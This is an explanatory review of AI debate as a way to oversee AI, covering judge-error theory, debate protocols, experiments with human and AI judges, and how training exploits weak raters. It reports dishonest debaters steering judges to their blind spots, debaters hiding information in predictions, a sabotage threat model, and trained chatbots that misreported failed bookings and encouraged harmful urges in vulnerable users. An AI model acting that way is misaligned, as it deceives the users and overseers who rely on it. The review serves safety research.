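### The opponent chooses the question

A judge needs to read very little of such a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines "debate query complexity" as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no pieces of information) that a judge must read to decide correctly. If Alice writes out a calculation with m simple steps and Bob disputes one of them, log₂(m) + 3 bits are enough. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits, of which 20 identify the disputed step and three give its result and two inputs.

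The judge's decision therefore depends on one step that a debater chose. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13) and is right about every other number up to 1,000. Alice says there are 169 primes and counts 91 as one of them. Each of her false counts includes 91, so Bob can only lead the debate to that number, and the judge rules for Alice. If Alice had honestly said 168, a dishonest Bob could have led the debate to 91 and won. A judge who is right about 99.9% of the numbers therefore gets this question wrong every time.

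This judge would also have counted 169 after checking all 1,000 numbers alone. In these proofs, debate reproduces the answer the judge would have reached by working through the whole argument, including any of the judge's mistakes that affect the result.

A judge's mistakes do less damage when debaters can't predict them. In the example of 40 judgments, each is wrong 2% of the time. If the errors are random each time the judge is asked, a debate that checks one judgment is right 98% of the time. If the judge always gets the same 2% of questions wrong and the debaters know which, a dishonest debater can win whenever any of the 40 judgments is among them. The debate is then right only 45% of the time, no better than if the judge had to make all 40 judgments.

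In an early experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them. Its errors on random pixels were spread fairly widely, but its errors in debates were concentrated where it was weakest. Successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, because the judge was easily convinced that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9.

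These debaters could search for good moves with full access to the judge. Debaters that learn through training may miss some of a judge's weaknesses, and their opponents may also restrain them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that adding an opponent makes a model less likely to fool an AI judge during training.

### Judges whose answers vary

Theorists usually model the judge as a "human oracle", a function that returns an answer to each question. In the simplest version, the same question always gets the same answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) also allows the answer to vary at random. Each question has a fixed probability of a "yes", and the oracle draws its answer independently each time.

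One such oracle could ask a random member of the example population of 70 careful, 20 guessing and 10 hostile supervisors, and would give the right answer to any question 73% of the time. When the right answer is "yes", an honest debater in this model has to predict that 73% of people will say "yes", rather than say what is true. In the other imaginary group, where everyone is wrong on the same 27% of questions, an honest debater would have to predict the wrong answer to those questions.

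Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher's plan is to collect studies, leave out any with a clear flaw in their methods, and analyse the rest. Alice carries out the plan and Bob checks it:

1. At each step that needs human judgment, Alice predicts how likely a person is to say "yes". For example, Alice might predict that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study.
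2. The debaters jointly draw a random number that neither can control, and use it to turn the prediction into a "yes" or a "no".
3. Alice continues with that answer. Bob can stop the debate at any step and dispute the prediction.
4. If Bob does, the judge puts that one question to many people. Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to the prediction, and otherwise Bob wins.
5. If Bob never objects, Alice's final answer stands.

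The joint random number solves a problem that Irving and colleagues left open. If Alice could choose the outcomes, she could pick ones that each look plausible but together lead to a very unlikely conclusion.

The protocol also requires the plan to be stable. A plan is "K-Lipschitz" if changing the probabilities of people's answers by at most some amount changes the probability of the final answer by less than K times that amount. For example, K is 100 for a plan that succeeds only if people say "yes" to all of 100 questions, which they always do. If the chance of each "yes" dropped to 99%, this plan would succeed only 37% of the time. K is only about 3 for a plan that follows the majority of answers to 101 questions, each with a 73% chance of a "yes".

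The number of people the judge must ask about a disputed step is

r = 192 × d² × ln(100), where d is 150 × K, rounded up

For K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 19.9 million. For K = 100, r is about 199 billion.

These figures come from the proof and are not estimates of what a real debate would require. The proof uses generous constants, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, would reduce the 19.9 million to about 3.3 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a computer-checked version with different constants, and they recommend trusting those over the ones in the paper. The theoretical achievement is that r doesn't depend on the length of the plan, so a plan with a million steps needs no more answers than one with a hundred if K is the same.

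The plan needs so many answers largely because Alice's predictions have to be very precise. With K = 1, the judge rejects a prediction that differs from the observed share by one-sixth of a percentage point. About 400 answers are enough to estimate a share to within five percentage points, but the plan would then have to give the right result even when many predictions are off by that much.

Asking the same 100 people repeatedly would not provide the independent answers the proof requires, and even a perfect estimate of people's answers would not show whether those answers are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when the oracle is wrong on some questions no matter how often one asks.

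The theory also assumes that the judge's answers don't depend on anything else the debaters have said. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can shift each prediction slightly without losing, and use these shifts to convey information unrelated to the question. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A debater could also win honestly while choosing examples that make one company look good. Checking for consistent shifts across rounds makes it harder to convey information through predictions, but gives the judge more work.

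### Letting the critic overwrite some answers

In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Hilton and Irving proposed a way to deal with systematic human error. They assume that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones. In the debate, Alice tries to show that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob may mark at most a share ε of all questions. Whenever the debate uses a person's answer to a marked question, Bob can replace it with any other answer.

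With 10,000 equally likely questions and an ε of 1%, Bob can mark 100. If people are wrong on at most 100 of the questions, an honest Bob can correct all their mistakes, so Alice can't win by exploiting them. But a dishonest Bob can spoil 100 correct answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can therefore win only with an argument that holds up whichever 100 answers Bob changes.

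Many ordinary arguments would not survive if Bob changed the answers to 100 of the 10,000 questions. If a conclusion depends on 40 judgments all being right, Bob needs to change only one. An argument that relies on the majority of 500 answers survives if at least 351 of them support it, because at least 251 still do after Bob changes 100. Even when every answer supports the conclusion, a majority argument needs at least 201 questions to withstand 100 changes. Protecting each of the 40 judgments this way would take a separate set of 201 questions for each, or 8,040 of the 10,000.

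The required redundancy grows with the error rate. For the group of people who are all wrong on the same 27% of questions, Bob would need to be able to change 2,700 answers, so a majority argument would need at least 5,401 questions.

Listing every marked question in advance would be impractical for Bob. Hilton and Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. The judge asks Cliff whether each question that comes up is marked, then resets him so that earlier questions can't affect later decisions. The judge can also test Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that the share of marked ones stays below ε. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal before the debate begins, and Hilton and Irving had no complete solution to this. They were also unsure how much of the result would hold for debaters with realistic computing power.

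### One percent of which questions?

An error rate of 1% has to refer to some set of questions. It could be the questions people normally answer, or the questions that trained debaters put to them. The two sets could be very different, because debaters may learn to ask strange questions that people rarely encounter.

If people are wrong on 100 of 10,000 ordinary questions and the debaters always steer towards those 100, people will be wrong every time a debate consults them. Hilton and Irving conclude that a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't make debate safe. Bob's power to change answers doesn't solve this. If the limit on marking refers to ordinary questions, Bob can mark all 100 questions the debates use, and Alice can never win. If it refers to the questions the debates use, the developer has to show that people answer 99% of those correctly.

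The developer can identify those questions by running the trained debaters. It is harder to establish how often people answer them correctly, and further training may change the questions.

One commenter on the post asked how to measure ε when many of the questions have no answer key. The reply was that a team of experts with plenty of time can sometimes provide more accurate answers for comparison. This requires knowing which questions to test, and it wouldn't reveal mistakes that the experts share. A second suggestion in the reply was to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful results, then lower it slightly. That would show how much error the task can tolerate, but not how much people make. If people are wrong on 3% of questions and the debates stop being useful at 2%, the developer would choose a value just below 2% and the protocol would not be safe.

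Another objection comes from replacing the human with an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, only a tiny share of all possible questions is relevant, so Bob can change every relevant answer. Alice can then prove only what she could have proved without the oracle. Similarly, if only 60 of 10,000 questions bear on whether a piece of software is secure and Bob can change the answers to 100, he can change all 60.

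The objection assumes that Bob knows the subject of the debate before choosing what to mark. The proposed protocol fits this assumption, because Cliff is a copy of Bob made after the question is set. Making Bob choose earlier would prevent most of this targeting, but an honest Bob would then have to know in advance which questions people get wrong on every subject.

### Protocols for arguments that tolerate mistakes

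Some arguments survive wrong answers without any change to the rules of debate, and two protocols from 2026 take advantage of this.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires two equally capable systems that have a real incentive to oppose each other, and that at least one of them must tell the truth. Their protocols use only one AI, which reports the result of a calculation that uses many human answers. The judge checks some of those answers with people. The calculation must be "ε-robust", meaning its result stays the same if at most a share ε of the answers change.

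Suppose it uses 10,000 answers and can tolerate 100 wrong ones. To change the result, an AI has to misreport more than 100. A judge who checks 459 answers at random has a 99% chance of catching at least one false report. The AI has to commit to its answers before it knows which ones the judge will check. The full protocols also have to verify that the AI asked the right questions, since some questions may depend on earlier answers. In the most efficient version, the number of checks is proportional to 1/ε.

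The 1% margin in this example also has to cover human error. If people are wrong on 60 of the answers, an AI may need to misreport only 41 more to change the result, and 459 checks would miss all 41 about 15% of the time.

Chen and colleagues think requiring robustness is natural, because a conclusion that depends on every human answer being right isn't worth much. To make a calculation more robust, they suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people, though this doesn't help with systematic errors. They also cite a proof that no such debate protocol can work for every calculation that relies on an oracle. If every answer matters, the judge may have to check them all.

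The other protocol keeps both debaters and deals with "obfuscated arguments", which are false arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. Even a judge who never makes a mistake can't help if nobody points out the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), one AI divides a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates the probability of each. The method works when small errors in those probabilities don't change the conclusion.

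*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes this condition a rule of the debate. Alice divides a claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob then either picks one of the smaller claims to debate further or shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes, in which case Alice loses.

For example, suppose Alice argues that an assumption is justified because most published papers support it, and claims that two-thirds do. If at most half actually do, she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she counts as supporting it. Bob can pick one of those at random and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a mistake. If Alice instead claims that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single mistake would change the result. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so the rule lets him object.

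Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 in the first case. If Alice has to divide the claim three times and ρ is 4 each time, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim. About 300 debates would catch a false conclusion with 99% probability. If every larger claim divides into 99 smaller ones, checking the whole argument would mean checking 970,299 claims.

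In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. The 2025 protocol guaranteed honesty only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better without knowing something about how people judge. Without such knowledge, any protocol with d levels needs a number of human answers at least proportional to ρ^d. Evidence about the kinds of mistakes people make could therefore improve debate in ways that better rules alone can't.

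The limit on sensitivity also protects somewhat against human error. Suppose 72 of 99 papers support a claim. If people wrongly reject 6 of those, Alice can still claim the support of the other 66, which is two-thirds of the total, as in the first case, and reach the right conclusion. If people wrongly reject 22, the remaining 50 are still a majority, but Bob can object that this majority is too sensitive, and Alice loses although the claim is true. If people wrongly reject 23, the majority changes, and honest debaters will reach the wrong answer.

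### Human error in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

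1. Training has brought the agent close to the best strategy in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this way makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the share of mistakes low while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with that many mistakes.

Here the small share refers to the AI's mistakes, whereas Hilton and Irving's ε refers to people's.

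Human error matters most for the second claim. Buhl and colleagues assume "good human input", meaning the judgments used in training reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions people are asked to judge in debates. Some of those judgments may come from a model that imitates people, so the model's errors matter too. If the assumption is false, success on the first and third claims can make things worse, because the agent would come close to the best strategy in a game that rewards some lies, and further training would keep it there.

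The paper uses a setting that makes the assumption easier to defend. The agent works on technical questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days, such as how a piece of software should store information for later use. The paper excludes questions that require value judgments and predicts less systematic human bias on the rest. One copy of the agent only answers questions. Another runs experiments in a data centre that has no outside connection and that the developer resets after each run.

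These limits allow for some wrong answers, as long as each does little damage, but they protect less against mistakes that all favor the same conclusion. If 100 of 10,000 research results are wrong for unrelated reasons, later work may expose many of them. If all 100 make the same safety method look better than it is, the developer may adopt it. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety case of this kind. It would require good human input, a way to rule out obfuscated arguments, and evidence that the agent isn't avoiding certain strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced.

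### The case for juries

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata examine what happens when the assumption of good human input fails. "Judge hacking" means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the risk.

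A jury can help even if each member always makes the same mistakes, as long as different members make different ones. Suppose each judge is always wrong on 2% of questions, and a dishonest debater wins if it can reach any question that most of the jury gets wrong. The table shows how often such a question exists.

| Jury | 40 questions within reach | A million questions within reach |
|---|---|---|
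| One judge | 55% | nearly 100% |
| Three judges with unrelated mistakes | 5% | nearly 100% |
| Eleven judges with unrelated mistakes | less than 0.01% | 3% |
| Eleven judges who share a tenth of their mistakes | 8% | nearly 100% |

Three judges are enough for a short argument but not for a long one, where a debater can choose from a million questions and will find one that fools two of the three. With eleven judges whose mistakes are unrelated, the debater will almost never find a question that fools a majority. But if even a tenth of the judges' mistakes are shared, they are all wrong on 0.2% of questions, and adding more judges of the same kind doesn't lower that rate.

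A developer choosing a jury for debate should therefore look for people who make different mistakes, even if some are slightly less accurate on average. In the earlier example, the jury would need enough security engineers to win the vote on security flaws, since a debater could otherwise steer every debate towards the flaws that the other members miss.

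## Experiments with human judges in debates

### Early experiments

The first experiments with human judges, by Parrish and colleagues in 2022, found that debates of one or two turns did not make people more accurate on hard reading-comprehension questions. Results were better in two later studies, which let the debaters but not the judge read the source text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters and found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Human judges in that study reached 88% accuracy.

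The hidden text probably explains much of the difference. If the question is whether a character in a long story sold the house, a debater can quote the sentence about the sale, and the judge needs little skill to use it. A quote is less likely to help a judge who can already read every line of a program but can't follow it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate experiments often use judges who lack the decisive evidence. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges without hiding anything from them, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

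### Judges who disagree about COVID-19

People also bring their own beliefs to a debate. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. In each debate session, a judge rated a claim true or false, then read three rounds of argument between two copies of GPT-4o and could question either side. In each consultancy session, one copy of GPT-4o argued for a single position, and that position was right in about half the sessions. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

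| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. The paper's headline figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are how much more accurate judges were after debate than after consultancy. The 4.7-point difference is not statistically significant. The two figures differ so much because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

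Mainstream judges seem to have trusted a lone AI consultant too readily. When they had the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they changed their minds 61% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptics. When the consultant was right and the judge was wrong, both groups changed their minds about three-quarters of the time.

All 68 judges did consultancy first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates based on thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. This weakens the comparison between debate and consultancy, because the debate judges had more practice and may have been better at using arguments, although their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher. The seven-point gain within the debate sessions doesn't depend on this comparison, but nobody measured how much judges would have gained from thinking about the claim on their own for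 the same 11 minutes.

### Debaters who use rhetorical tricks

The debaters in the COVID-19 study relied mostly on conflicting evidence and rarely appealed to emotion. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (October 2026) told some debaters to use rhetorical tricks.

They built 68 debates from four detective stories with known culprits. One AI accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom the story's readers had blamed most. Judges saw only the debate, which had three turns for each side. Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 in which one side used one of four techniques:

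- anchoring, which here meant building later arguments around the side's own opening facts;
- fallacies, such as presenting a false choice between two explanations;
- legal or forensic jargon;
- extra length.

The side using the technique told the truth in half of these debates, so the researchers could separate persuasion from correctness. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and received a 50-cent bonus if they chose the side that accused the culprit.

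The techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the gap between the first speaker's win rates in the statistical model, which were 69% when the first speaker used a technique and 52% when the opponent did. Estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but only about 75 people saw each technique, and none of the four effects was statistically significant on its own.

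The ordinary debates complicate this result. In those, the first speaker won 71% of verdicts, slightly more than the 67% it actually won when it used a technique. The second speaker won 29% in ordinary debates and 50% when it used a technique. The model assumes that a technique helps both speakers equally, but compared with the ordinary debates, the techniques helped only the second speaker. This could be chance, since only 72 people judged ordinary debates.

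Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested each manipulated debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points are therefore closer to what an AI could achieve by trying several versions on a stand-in for the judge than to the effect of ordinary rhetoric on people. A debater that could practise on people might do better.

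Judges were right about half the time, no better than guessing, in both the ordinary and the manipulated debates. But accuracy varied widely between stories, from 29% to 72% among judges who explained their verdicts. In a story about a stolen necklace, the culprit's pointed heels had marked the carpet, while an innocent colonel had suspiciously large coat pockets. Of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence in that story, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the other 16.

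Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). The paper attributes this to speaking order. But every debate about a given story used the same order, and the truthful side spoke first in debates about the two stories that judges found easiest, so differences between the stories could explain the result.

After the verdict, participants said whether they had noticed biased arguing. In the manipulated debates, 55% said yes, compared with 49% in the ordinary ones. The 30% who correctly named the manipulated side had voted for it less often than other participants (48% compared with 63%). But they were no more accurate, because distrusting that side was a mistake whenever it was telling the truth. Some of them may also have called a side biased because they had already voted against it.

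### Judges who start with a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) also examines judges' prior beliefs, but on subjects that few people know well. For example, participants first said whether anyone had built aircraft that fly reliably at supersonic speeds. They then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. The first was that the government banned supersonic passenger flights. The second was that it funded research and concluded that such flights were not viable, which is false but fits the belief that the aircraft don't exist. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, participants chose again.

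The five experiments included 507 people, but the main result comes from 92 of them. Another 80 questioned a single AI consultant.

| General belief at the start | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 61.7% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| False | 20.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| All | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The debate group started out less accurate than random guessing because of how the researchers built the sample. They wanted about half the judges to hold the false general belief, so they removed some responses at random when one side was too large. People with the false belief usually chose the false statement that matched it.

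Accuracy after the debate was still modest. Of 92 people choosing between two statements, 53 chose the right one, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The evidence that accuracy improved is stronger, since 19 people switched to the right answer and only four switched away from it. The debate and consultancy groups were both small, so chance could also explain why the debate group had higher final accuracy.

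In a separate experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. It is therefore unclear whether a debate that corrects someone's belief on one point also helps them answer related questions.

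### Juries of three

To test juries, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The members never met, and the researchers combined their answers afterwards.

| How the group decides | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% (31 groups) | 62.5% (45 groups) |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% (33 groups) | 65.3% (47 groups) |

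Both methods gained 19 points, more than single judges did. Part of this gain comes from the low starting accuracy, since by the Condorcet theorem voting makes a group less accurate when its members are usually wrong. In the three experiments that supplied the jurors, individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate. A majority vote among three independent people with that accuracy would be right 63% of the time, almost exactly what the groups achieved. Weighting votes by confidence produced only two more correct verdicts than an ordinary vote, too few to show that it works better.

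Discussion did not improve accuracy in another experiment, in which 127 people read a debate and then talked it over online in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Among people who instead discussed the question with two AI models, each arguing for one side, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

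### AI models as judges

The same paper tested AI models as judges of the debates. Most of them already knew most of the answers.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
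| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The small open models tended to favour whichever argument came first. After the debate, Gemma was right 68% of the time when the true argument came first and 27% when it came second.

To imitate mistaken judges, the researchers also instructed some models to hold the false general belief. Under this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The researchers also told these models to change their view if the arguments were strong enough, so the results may partly reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

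Panels of AI judges gave mixed results too. Seven judges were not significantly more accurate than three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Discussion significantly improved accuracy, from 58% to 64%, only in panels of seven that used a mix of models, each with a different demographic profile. The experiment can't show whether the mix of models or the profiles caused the improvement.

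Rahman and colleagues had more success with profiles. When GPT-4o judged debates about COVID-19, it was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as the human judges. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers gave it and the debaters profiles of the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs. It is not obvious why this helped, since half of those judges held sceptical views.

### Which judges gain

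The published percentages also show how often judges corrected a wrong answer and how often they gave up a right one. The table covers the two studies that recorded judges' answers beforehand.

| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 45% | 15% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Science and technology, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

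Judges corrected at least as many of their mistakes with consultancy as with debate. Debate's advantage was that judges kept more of their right answers, presumably because one debater always defended the right answer.

Judges who are often wrong therefore have the most to gain. At the rates for debates about COVID-19, a group that starts at 50% accuracy would rise to 65%, while a group that starts at 90% would fall to 81%. A group that starts at about 75% would break even. These estimates are rough because better judges probably give up fewer right answers. GPT-5.2 gave up about 1% of its right answers, so it gained from debate despite starting at 85%.

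The same reasoning helps explain why people who started with false beliefs gained so much in the study by Carro and colleagues. Those people corrected 13 of their 36 wrong answers, and people with true beliefs corrected 6 of 18, which is nearly the same rate, but the first group had more mistakes to correct. Even so, in every experiment in that study, people who started with a false belief were still right less than half the time at the end.

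The comparison with consultancy also depends on how often the consultant is right. In the COVID-19 study, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when the consultant was wrong. If judges reacted the same way to a consultant who was right more than about 70% of the time, consultancy would beat debate. Many AI models exceed 70% on questions like these. The argument for debate is therefore strongest when a developer can't assume that the AI is trying to give the right answer.

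### Whether confidence identifies good judges

If confident judges were usually right, a developer could keep their verdicts and send the rest to someone else. The results of Carro and colleagues support this idea. In their debate and discussion experiments, 61% of all verdicts were right after the debate, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. These confident verdicts made up only 28% of the total.

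In the detective debates, by contrast, people who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. People who reported high familiarity with detective stories and puzzles were right less often (42%) than people who reported low familiarity (58%). One possible reason for the different results is that each detective story had a tempting wrong answer, which can make people both confident and wrong.

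The COVID-19 study measured confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. But if every judge had reported 70% confidence after every debate, the score would have been 0.21. So the judges' stated confidence was less accurate than a constant 70%, although it might still help to rank verdicts.

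Judges in that study corrected 62% of the wrong answers they had held with low confidence before the debate, but only 33% of those they had held with high confidence. A developer who relies on confident judges may therefore keep some of the mistakes that debate corrects least often.

### Why averages say little about the worst cases

A dishonest debater can win by steering towards questions that most judges get wrong. The detective story about a missing briefcase, which judges got right 29% of the time, may be one of them. If 11 people with that accuracy voted independently, the majority would be right about 7% of the time. Carro and colleagues could not have found such cases in their main experiment, because they spread 92 judges over 100 questions. They acknowledge that their results concern average cases.

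The judges in that experiment and in the detective study also read fixed transcripts. They couldn't ask about points that confused them, although asking had helped in one of Irving and Askell's informal debates. The debaters couldn't exploit a particular judge's misunderstandings either. Live debates could therefore turn out better or worse.

The participants were probably more careful than many working raters. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues admitted only people with a 100% approval rate for earlier work on the recruitment site, and Carro and colleagues kept 507 of about 690 recruits. Both teams removed people who failed a check or worked too fast. As far as anyone knows, no participant wanted the wrong side to win.

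The results of such experiments therefore apply mostly to the careful supervisors in the example population of 70 careful, 20 guessing and 10 hostile. Suppose careful supervisors are right 60% of the time on hard questions, and debate raises this to 70%. If the guessers stay at 50% and the hostile supervisors are always wrong, the whole group's accuracy rises only from 52% to 59%. In practice, hostile supervisors may not always know the right answer, and a good debate could help them find it and vote against it.

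## How training finds and exploits the weakest supervisors

The debaters in these experiments had not practised on their judges, but a model in training gets a lot of practice on its supervisors. Each round of training makes the approved outputs more common, including those approved by mistake. A supervisor who is nearly always right about ordinary outputs can therefore be wrong about most of what the trained model produces.

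### How an error rate of 1% becomes 99%

Suppose a model can give 1,000 different answers to a question, all equally likely. A rater scores 990 of them correctly. The other ten contain a serious error that the rater misses, and they are so well written that the rater scores them highest.

If the developer uses one answer at random, it has a 1% chance of being one of the ten bad answers. If the rater scores ten random answers and the developer uses the top-rated one, the chance is 10%. With 100 answers it is 65%, and with all 1,000 it is 100%. Teaching the rater to spot nine of the ten errors wouldn't help a developer who picks from all 1,000, because the tenth bad answer would still get the highest rating.

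Training makes highly rated answers more likely instead of picking one from a list, but the effect is similar. Suppose the ten bad answers score 2 points higher than the rest, which all get the same score. By the formula used earlier for short and long answers, the trained model gives a bad answer 7% of the time if the penalty for moving away from the original model has strength τ = 1. Weakening the penalty to τ = 0.5 raises this to 36%, and τ = 0.2 raises it to more than 99%. The rater is no worse than before, and a test on the original model's answers would still show an error rate of 1%.

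When several raters score the answers, a careless minority can decide which one wins. Suppose 70 careful raters and 20 who only skim give scores from 0 to 10. A confident answer with a small error scores 1 point lower than a sound answer with each careful rater, but 5 points higher with each skimmer. Its total is 30 points higher, so training favours it although most raters like it less. This can get worse as a model improves, because once nearly all its answers satisfy the careful raters, most of the remaining differences in score come from the skimmers.

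The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this kind of selection in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many answers to each question, and a weaker model rated them. On programming problems, choosing the top-rated of up to 20 answers gave fewer correct programs than choosing at random. On visual puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points. The ratings went up in both cases, so a developer without an answer key couldn't have told them apart. When the weaker model also read a critique of each program, selection no longer lowered accuracy. The main experiments covered only 28 questions.

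### Users who are easy to influence

A model that can tell its supervisors apart can give each one whatever that person approves, so it doesn't need an answer that pleases them on average.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, it chatted with the users, and a language model predicted how each user would rate the replies. Training then made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, as a company might do with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

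| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chats | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use or violence | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a faulty booking tool | Not mentioning the fault | Say the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
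| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and larger models of up to 27 billion parameters learned it too.

At first every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues thought this unrealistic for the therapy-style chats, so they repeated that experiment with two kinds of user. Some had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, and they approved when it encouraged a harmful urge. The others seemed independent and approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were easy to influence, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The result held even when the descriptions didn't call these users gullible.

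An invented example shows why training leads to this. Suppose 98 of 100 users prefer cautious advice and two prefer encouragement.

| Advice the model gives | Approval from the 98 | Approval from the two | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious to everyone | 80% | 40% | 79.2% |
| Encouraging to everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encouraging only to the two | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

The two users would have almost no influence if the model couldn't tell users apart. But it can, so harming them raises average approval by one percentage point, a change that a developer tracking the average would hardly notice.

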